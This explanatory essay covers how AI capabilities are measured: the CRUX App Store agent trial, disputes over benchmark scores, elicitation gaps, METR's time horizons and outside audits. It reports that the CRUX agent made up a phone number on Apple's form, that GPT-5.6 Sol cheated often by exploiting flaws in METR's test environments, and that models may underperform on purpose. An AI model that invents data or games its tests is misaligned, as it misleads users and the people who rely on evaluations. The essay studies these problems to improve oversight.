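Kapoor and colleagues began their own project, CRUX, by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could cope with the paperwork: security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms, screenshots and Apple's review. Setting up the virtual Mac and accounts the agent needed took about eight hours of human work. They also did two dry runs that stopped short of submission. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests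 for help.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, such as a security dialog that software may not operate, or to a crash in the software running the agent. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After asking for help, it found a key that let it carry on.

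The whole run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being prompted, the agent handed the checks to subordinate agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

The logs also showed something not visible in the outcome, which is that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, choosing one reserved for use in fiction. Earlier it had asked for help with the login details, so Kapoor and colleagues could not have predicted whether it would ask again or make something up. They suspect that their warning about avoidable requests encouraged it to make up the number. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors.

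"One avoidable intervention" fairly measures the agent's ability, but it would mislead a customer, who would have needed somebody available for all five interventions. Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the crash on infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

They list seven weaknesses of the method. Other researchers can't easily reproduce a run. With so few runs, luck can outweigh the difference between two agents, so the trials can't rank them. A success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the work takes a lot of expert time. The logs can be so long that reviewers miss things. Human help makes it hard to tell how much the agent did alone. Finally, an agent may find a ready-made answer online, and one that takes the same test a year later will have more to find because the internet changes.

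Their six recommendations deal with some of these problems:

1. State which capability the trial measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Allow human help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, for example with a second AI system that flags anything odd. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the invented phone number only in a later review.
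5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

With its October release, OpenAI published average computing costs, the number of problems and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts. Apple published none of these with its 2024 video.

### What one trial is worth

Kapoor and colleagues argue that one well-documented success may be enough to show what agents can do at their best. They mostly agree with the objection that a sample of one shows nothing about typical performance, but they reply that only questions about average performance need a large sample. They also argue that what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon become common, and that institutions can use the time in between to prepare.

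A single success does give a little evidence about typical performance. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would probably fail its only attempt, so a success is some evidence against a rate that low. This holds only if there really was one attempt and the researchers would also have published a failure. Even then, the result is quite compatible with a rate of 30% or 95%. A single failure is equally weak evidence. If Opus 4.6 had failed, that would not have shown that agents can't publish apps, and it would have been even weaker evidence about the models that have replaced it.

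How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Apple has to worry about people using agents to flood the App Store with junk. If the agent got only one app in five past the reviewers and each attempt cost $25, a spammer would still pay just $125 in computing for each published app, and the failed submissions would also clog the review queue. Apple therefore had reason to prepare without knowing the success rate, and Kapoor and colleagues told the company about their result four weeks before publishing it. But a small business that wants an agent to handle its apps unsupervised needs to know how often the agent succeeds, how good the apps are and how often it enters false information on a form. It can't learn any of this from one run.

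The early-warning argument is weaker on timing. If Federighi's account is right, Apple had a working version of the personalised Siri in June 2024, and customers still waited more than two years. An isolated success may also depend on conditions that don't last. Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections to the breathing app, so the trial did not show how the agent would deal with a rejection. Apple could also respond to many such apps by making its review stricter.

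Some of the missing numbers would have been cheap to get. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $975 on waiting for Apple's reply. At $25 each, the same money would have paid for the agent to build another 39 apps without submitting them, as in the dry runs. That would have given a fairly good estimate of the success rate for everything except Apple's review.

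## Benchmark scores reported by developers and repeated by outsiders

Unlike most demonstrations, a benchmark score is based on a known number of tasks. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so a model that scores 90% got about 20 of them wrong. Outsiders can also run the test. But the score depends on many choices that can't be inferred from the benchmark's name, so a developer and an outsider can both run the test honestly and get very different scores.

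### How a launch score is produced

To run a benchmark, the tester picks a version of the model, connects to it, writes the instructions, decides how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets, and then extracts and grades the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes these steps in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

On GPQA Diamond the wording matters little. Popular testing programs all phrase the instructions differently, but when Epoch AI varied the wording and the randomness of one model's answers, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%. A range like that can be luck. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

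$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

If a model's true rate of correct answers is 77%, the standard error on a 198-question benchmark is about 3 percentage points, so a score 5 points above or below that rate would be unremarkable.

The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

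Outsiders who test an openly available model often rent access to it from a hosting company, which introduces errors. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or returned nothing, and one that used the same reasoning effort regardless of what the tester requested. These problems were worse for a newer model than for an established one. Outside scores may therefore be too low soon after an open model's release, when people are forming their first opinions of it.

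Developers can raise a score by letting the model answer each question many times and counting the most common answer. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If it gets the question right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the figure to about 15%. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI cut the number of votes on AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 64 to 8 between its o1 and o3 models. The same essay finds that only two of the numbers in Anthropic's table of SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are comparable with each other.

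Leaving out questions can also change a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

Even reporting the best score across effort settings, as OpenAI does, inflates the score slightly when effort makes no real difference. If luck typically moves a run's score by 2 points, the best of six equally good runs will average about 2.5 points too high.

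### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems, while o3 could solve over 25% with "aggressive" computing settings. OpenAI released the model in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result, which was around 10% according to The Tech Portal.

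*Nobody's Perfect* quotes several possible explanations from Epoch AI for why its score for o3 was lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since the November 2024 version had 180 problems and the one Epoch AI used had 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all the earlier problems and o3 had solved the same 45 again, it would have scored 15.5% even if it had failed every new one.

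ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, adapted for chat and products, with less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for cost and general usefulness.

A commenter from Epoch AI pointed out under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had disclosed two scores for o3 in its December announcement, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The commenter was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the higher level of performance from the model. The higher score attracted the attention, but the lower one was a good forecast of what customers would get.

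There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding quiet until the day o3 was announced. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that it had not been clear enough about the relationship and says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. That access makes it harder for outsiders to rule out special preparation, although the differences in version and computing power could explain the o3 gap without it.

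GPT-6 Astra soon scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which corresponds to solving 40 of the tier's 41 private problems held by Epoch AI. By then it was wrong to conclude from the earlier 10% that AI was poor at research mathematics.

### Eight developers' scores on GPQA

The gaps between developers' scores and outsiders' scores are much smaller on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models, each from a different developer.

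| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference is only 0.7 points. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed.)

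This is good evidence against large exaggeration on GPQA, but it doesn't rule out small exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a single developer could have added 3 points without failing the test. The comparison also covers only one model per company, from 2023 to 2025, and a multiple-choice benchmark with few settings to adjust. The result may not carry over to other benchmarks. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 passes, yet Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that Meta had "fudged" the model's benchmark results.

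### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, depend heavily on the settings. The score measures how efficiently a player finishes the levels, compared with the number of moves that people needed, rather than the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps a "semi-private" set, which it shows to models only during testing. The main scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are these:

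| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% on the same games in the same harness, so the difference reflects progress between the models. Changing the harness raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the same games. For Astra, the effect of the harness is roughly the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, although these are the best scores at different effort settings.

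Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% combines the effect of a better model with that of a better harness. OpenAI's launch table shows the two numbers side by side, with a footnote explaining Astra's harness. The Next Web repeated both numbers without the caveat and later acknowledged the omission in its own pages. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with its 7.8% is also wrong, because it makes a threefold gain look almost fivefold.

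The closest comparison of the two models with their reasoning preserved is Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Astra's 99.9% on a different set. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, which would mean that 38.3% is too low for a fair comparison. But Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones in the standard harness, so its score could instead be too high. The gap is so large that Astra was very probably much better than Sol under either harness.

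ARC Prize's full results show how much Astra's score depended on the harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". It scored 99.9% at the "high" setting and 98.6% at maximum, but ARC Prize does only one run per setting, so the 1.3-point gap isn't enough to show which setting is better. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

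#### The dispute about the harness

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness makes the company's models look weaker than they are. Staff who read Sol's attempts found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

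OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations, and its own products use both features. With both on, Sol also needed a sixth as much output. On this view, the 7.8% measured a weakened version of Sol that few customers would choose.

ARC Prize prefers a common harness because a higher score might otherwise mean only that one company had put more engineering into the software around its model. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

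François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted part of OpenAI's case in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. By September ARC Prize was publishing results from both kinds of harness.

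OpenAI is right that customers should look at the 99.9% score, since any developer can switch on the settings behind it and someone deciding whether to build a product on Astra would have no reason to leave them off. Scores obtained this way are less useful for ranking models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.2% in the standard harness, reached 99.95% with the company's own software. If a suitable harness can take both models to nearly 100%, that score no longer distinguishes them, but their standard-harness scores of 62.7% for Astra and 30.2% for Opus 5 still do.

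The common harness is not entirely neutral either, because it discards private reasoning, which does most harm to models trained to rely on it. A low score in this harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn new games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, but Astra's performance showed that these scores were not a lasting limit of language models.

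### Launch figures that changed

OpenAI kept editing Astra's launch post after publishing it on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed rate of made-up answers on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The listed FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now 87.8% again. Tier 4 has 41 problems, so the drop from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems.

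A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's scores at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher score. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports the draft's 98.6%.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most tests vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or running a test repeatedly under different conditions to get the highest score. Some changes helped a competitor, since OpenAI raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, was not surprised by late changes but wants companies to state what they changed in the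 test whenever they revise a score.

OpenAI's table lists scores of 39% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol on a set of recent browser flaws, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI says in a footnote that Sol scored low because the test stopped it after 300 turns, and that it reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that higher figure.

OpenAI's launch table also included an unflattering result from the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites this small difference as contradicting OpenAI's own tests.

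The result changed within a week. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, which gave more weight to private questions and dropped GPQA Diamond because models had nearly mastered it. Another update added harder programming and office tasks. By 9 September Astra's score had fallen to 53, level with Fable 5.1, and its lead over Sol had grown to six points, although the model was the same.

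The old index probably understated Astra's progress. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the harder programming tests, Astra leads Sol 59% to 40%. But on GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did worse and took only about half as many steps as Sol. A different choice of tests could have made Astra's six-point lead larger or smaller.

### When the test itself is flawed

Repeating a test carefully doesn't help if the test is flawed. Four kinds of fault are common, and each can make scores too high or too low.

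*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones, which usually makes its score too high. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is a likely example, because models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring what Matters* that a widely used benchmark can become a less reliable measure without anyone cheating, because developers keep the training methods that happen to raise its score.

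Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses older software flaws. OpenAI worried that contamination may have inflated that score, so it built the set of 20 recent browser flaws on which Astra scored 39%. Contamination could explain some of the drop, but OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, which could also have lowered the score.

Contamination can also make a model look worse than it is. If competing models were trained on the test answers and it was not, it will rank too low. A model may also repeat the memorised answer to a famous question even though the tester has changed a detail.

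Private questions help, but testers have to send them to the developer's computers, where they could leak. ARC Prize bars developers from keeping the data, releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, and checks the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak.

Faulty questions are more common in respected benchmarks than one might expect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models have to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which the company considered contaminated and badly designed.

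An automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the marked tasks and a researcher made the final decision on them. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each one separately. The review by the agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

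The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Those passes may include incomplete work, lucky guesses at unstated requirements and memorized solutions, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Even when a test is sound, a professional might not accept the code that passes it, and some models look for flaws in the tests and exploit them.

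FrontierMath also contained errors, which an update in June 2026 addressed in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected version, so they were probably too low. However, Stanford University (2025) warns that flawed questions can distort rankings by promoting weaker models and penalising better ones.

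*Saturation* hides differences near the top of a scale. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's table gives Astra 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and Sol 94.6%. Astra and Sol differ by about three questions out of 198. Someone who relied on this test would underestimate Astra's improvement and might think Gemini 3.8 Flash its equal, though Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Flash only 19.1%. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* considers GPQA and many other text-only reasoning tests saturated.

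The last fault is weak *construct validity*, which means that a test is a poor measure of the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may reflect chance.

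Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score there would overstate how well a model handles larger numbers. Strict format rules can understate a model's ability, because it may solve the problem but fail for putting the answer in the wrong form. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format.

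In their review, they consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, despite probable contamination and the lack of any analysis of the models' errors. They also ask for more clarity when people stretch a result on mathematics problems into a claim about logical reasoning. Many readers of launch posts make a similar leap from a score on some set of tasks to a broad ability such as "coding" or "research".

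When two reviewers read the same paper, their judgements agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The audit also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. Several scores in Astra's launch table come from OpenAI's internal tests. Reuel and Hardy could not find out how many questions the test on made-up answers has.

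## Outside testing before release and the search for an upper limit

Before releasing a model, a developer often has to argue that it *cannot* do something, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out AI research on its own. Test scores give weak support for that kind of argument, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a clearer prompt, better tools or more time. Leaving aside luck, leaked answers and cheating, a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and its actual ability may be much greater.

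### From a low score to "it cannot do this"

To turn a low score into an upper limit, a developer has to allow for what the testers missed and for what will change after the test. Roughly, the developer needs

$$S + G + I < T.$$

Here $S$ is the best score the testers reached. $G$ is the elicitation gap, or how much better the model would do with the best possible set-up. $I$ is the improvement expected before the next test, and $T$ is the level at which the ability becomes dangerous.

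Suppose danger begins at a score of 60%, and the developer adds 15 points for the gap and 10 for later improvement. A score of 20% becomes 45%, which is safe. A score of 40% is also below 60%, but it becomes 65%, so the developer can't rule the danger out.

Careful elicitation makes $G$ smaller, and the trend across earlier models helps testers estimate $I$. A safety margin has to cover whatever remains unknown. Testers can't measure $G$ directly, because if they knew of a better set-up they would use it. Past cases suggest that $G$ can be very large. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. On one set of hacking tests that Meta had run, other researchers raised a model's performance from 5% to 100% by setting it up better. Meta was still right that the model wasn't a dangerous hacker, but its tests didn't justify that conclusion.

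A model could also do badly on purpose. When METR (2025) tested GPT-5, it looked for signs of this and had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

### The companies' reports and their critics

Critics who reviewed developers' safety reports in 2025 found that many of the reports skipped these steps. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests the company reported, but OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 below the danger threshold. OpenAI also argued that its models were not dangerous at hacking because they did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. It had not said what result would be good enough, and its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the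 challenges.

The critics also found that some developers had elicited their models' abilities poorly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it but had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

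The companies, Anthropic most clearly, argued that some skills are prerequisites for more dangerous ones. For example, a model that can't break into a small practice network is unlikely to run a real attack, which involves more complex systems and defenders who respond. The logic is sound, and it spares developers from simulating a whole attack. But they still have to show that the model lacks the prerequisite skill, which is the original problem on a smaller scale, and the argument no longer applies once models acquire that skill.

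That happened quickly in AI research. In a November 2025 post quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk remarked that all of Anthropic's tests of this ability were close to saturation and that the company had very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. Wijk still suspected that its staff overestimated how much AI helped them.

Developers have since begun to publish fuller arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to introduce Risk Reports, which assess overall risk instead of only listing test results, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The revision also dropped a commitment to pause development under certain conditions.

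Outsiders can now review the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the first report did not adequately support its low estimate of the risk from automated research. METR noted that because the tests had saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge capability. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

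Anthropic's second report, in August, kept the risk at "low". A security blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds noticeably less conviction in the report and again mentions saturated tests. The critics of 2025 had asked companies to explain themselves, and Anthropic now does to a fair extent. Anthropic says it has to rely on judgement because its tests can no longer set an upper limit on its models' capabilities.

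### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability by how long the same work takes people, a scale that doesn't stop at 100%.

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Because the professionals don't know the project beforehand, a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and would take less time for someone who already knew the code.

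METR then adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Staff check that the model had a big enough computing budget, and use other language models and keyword searches to look for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time, which one can write as

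$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes people and $\beta$ is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ again maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

For a model with $h$ of four hours and $\beta$ of 1 (using natural logarithms), the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It predicts 99% only for tasks of about two and a half minutes. Real models have different slopes, but the curve always predicts 50% success at the horizon, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with four hours of work.

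AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

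One of the method's main designers, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that people read too much precision into the results. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The designer had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also vary with the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Statistical choices matter less. METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%.

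The designer has more confidence in the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months, but even that trend may not be steady enough to base a safety margin on. In the nine months after METR introduced the method, horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every three and a half months. If a danger began at eight times the current horizon, a developer would have three doublings before reaching it, which would take about 19 months at the older pace and ten and a half at the newer one.

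### When the tasks run out

The scale has no maximum in theory, but METR has a limited number of long tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Many of the 228 are variations on one another, since they come from only about 80 families.

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The same day, it added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

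Suppose a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model has an even chance of solving each. It will solve four or five of them about 19% of the time, which will make it look far more able than it is. If it solves one or none, it will look far less able. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of what the test can measure, and quoting it as "16 hours" treats a lower bound as an estimate.

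METR can't easily extend its tests with longer tasks. Tasks that take people weeks are expensive to build and time, and most human projects of that length involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. The designer points out that nobody has settled what a time horizon of several years would mean. It might describe an AI that completes a long project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole project alone.

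### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits flaws in the test environment, or uses methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

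| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | No interval published |

The usual rule counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. This may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

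Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, though it seems fairer. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the measurement rules out almost nothing. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

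Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating METR missed counted as success. METR also suspects that the wording of the tasks and the instructions in its harness affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might find a different rate of cheating in the same model.

Without a robust figure, METR relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. These suggested no big step beyond the best existing models, so METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

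METR had reasoned in a similar way in 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, noted that the result was on trend, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5. For Sol, METR had no usable measurement to compare with the trend, so it relied on the trend and the developer's own scores instead.

The conclusion is probably right. Fully automating AI research is far harder than METR's longest tasks, so Sol would have had to be very far above the trend to do it. The argument would be much weaker for a threshold closer to what current models can do. It is also weak evidence about the next model. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and judged that it met the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

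### Access and the right to publish

METR's agreement with OpenAI gave it more access than ordinary customers get. It received the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Each of these helps narrow the elicitation gap, since testers can see when a model fails because of a refusal or a faulty tool.

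In return, OpenAI had the right to review the post and to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR says in its note on independence that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR could publish anything that depended only on information now public. METR still warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

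Some of what companies remove is fairly minor. Sato, who works at METR, says the cuts to its GPT-5 report were the detailed wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Still, without the checklist's detailed wording, a reader can't tell how searching it was.

METR negotiated different terms for a risk assessment of several companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that participants received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A right to withdraw can bias the published record even without edits, because a company that expects a bad result can leave.

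METR takes no payment for this work, but it still depends on the goodwill of companies, which have provided access and free use of their models. Of the 15 evaluations on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. The list includes Claude Opus 5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra. Working with developers hasn't prevented METR from criticising them, as it published its finding that Anthropic's risk report didn't support the report's own conclusion.

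In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how much an outside assessment is worth. Three of the co-authors are METR employees.

At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. At AAL-3 they would rely on the company's statements even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

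The levels grade confidence in an audit, regardless of whether its findings are worrying or reassuring. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, which in AI can happen within days or weeks. METR's test of Sol looks like AAL-1 work because it concerned one model and relied partly on OpenAI's scores.

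### METR at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment came closer to AAL-2. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff examined whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model, and they held about 15 interviews, according to the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

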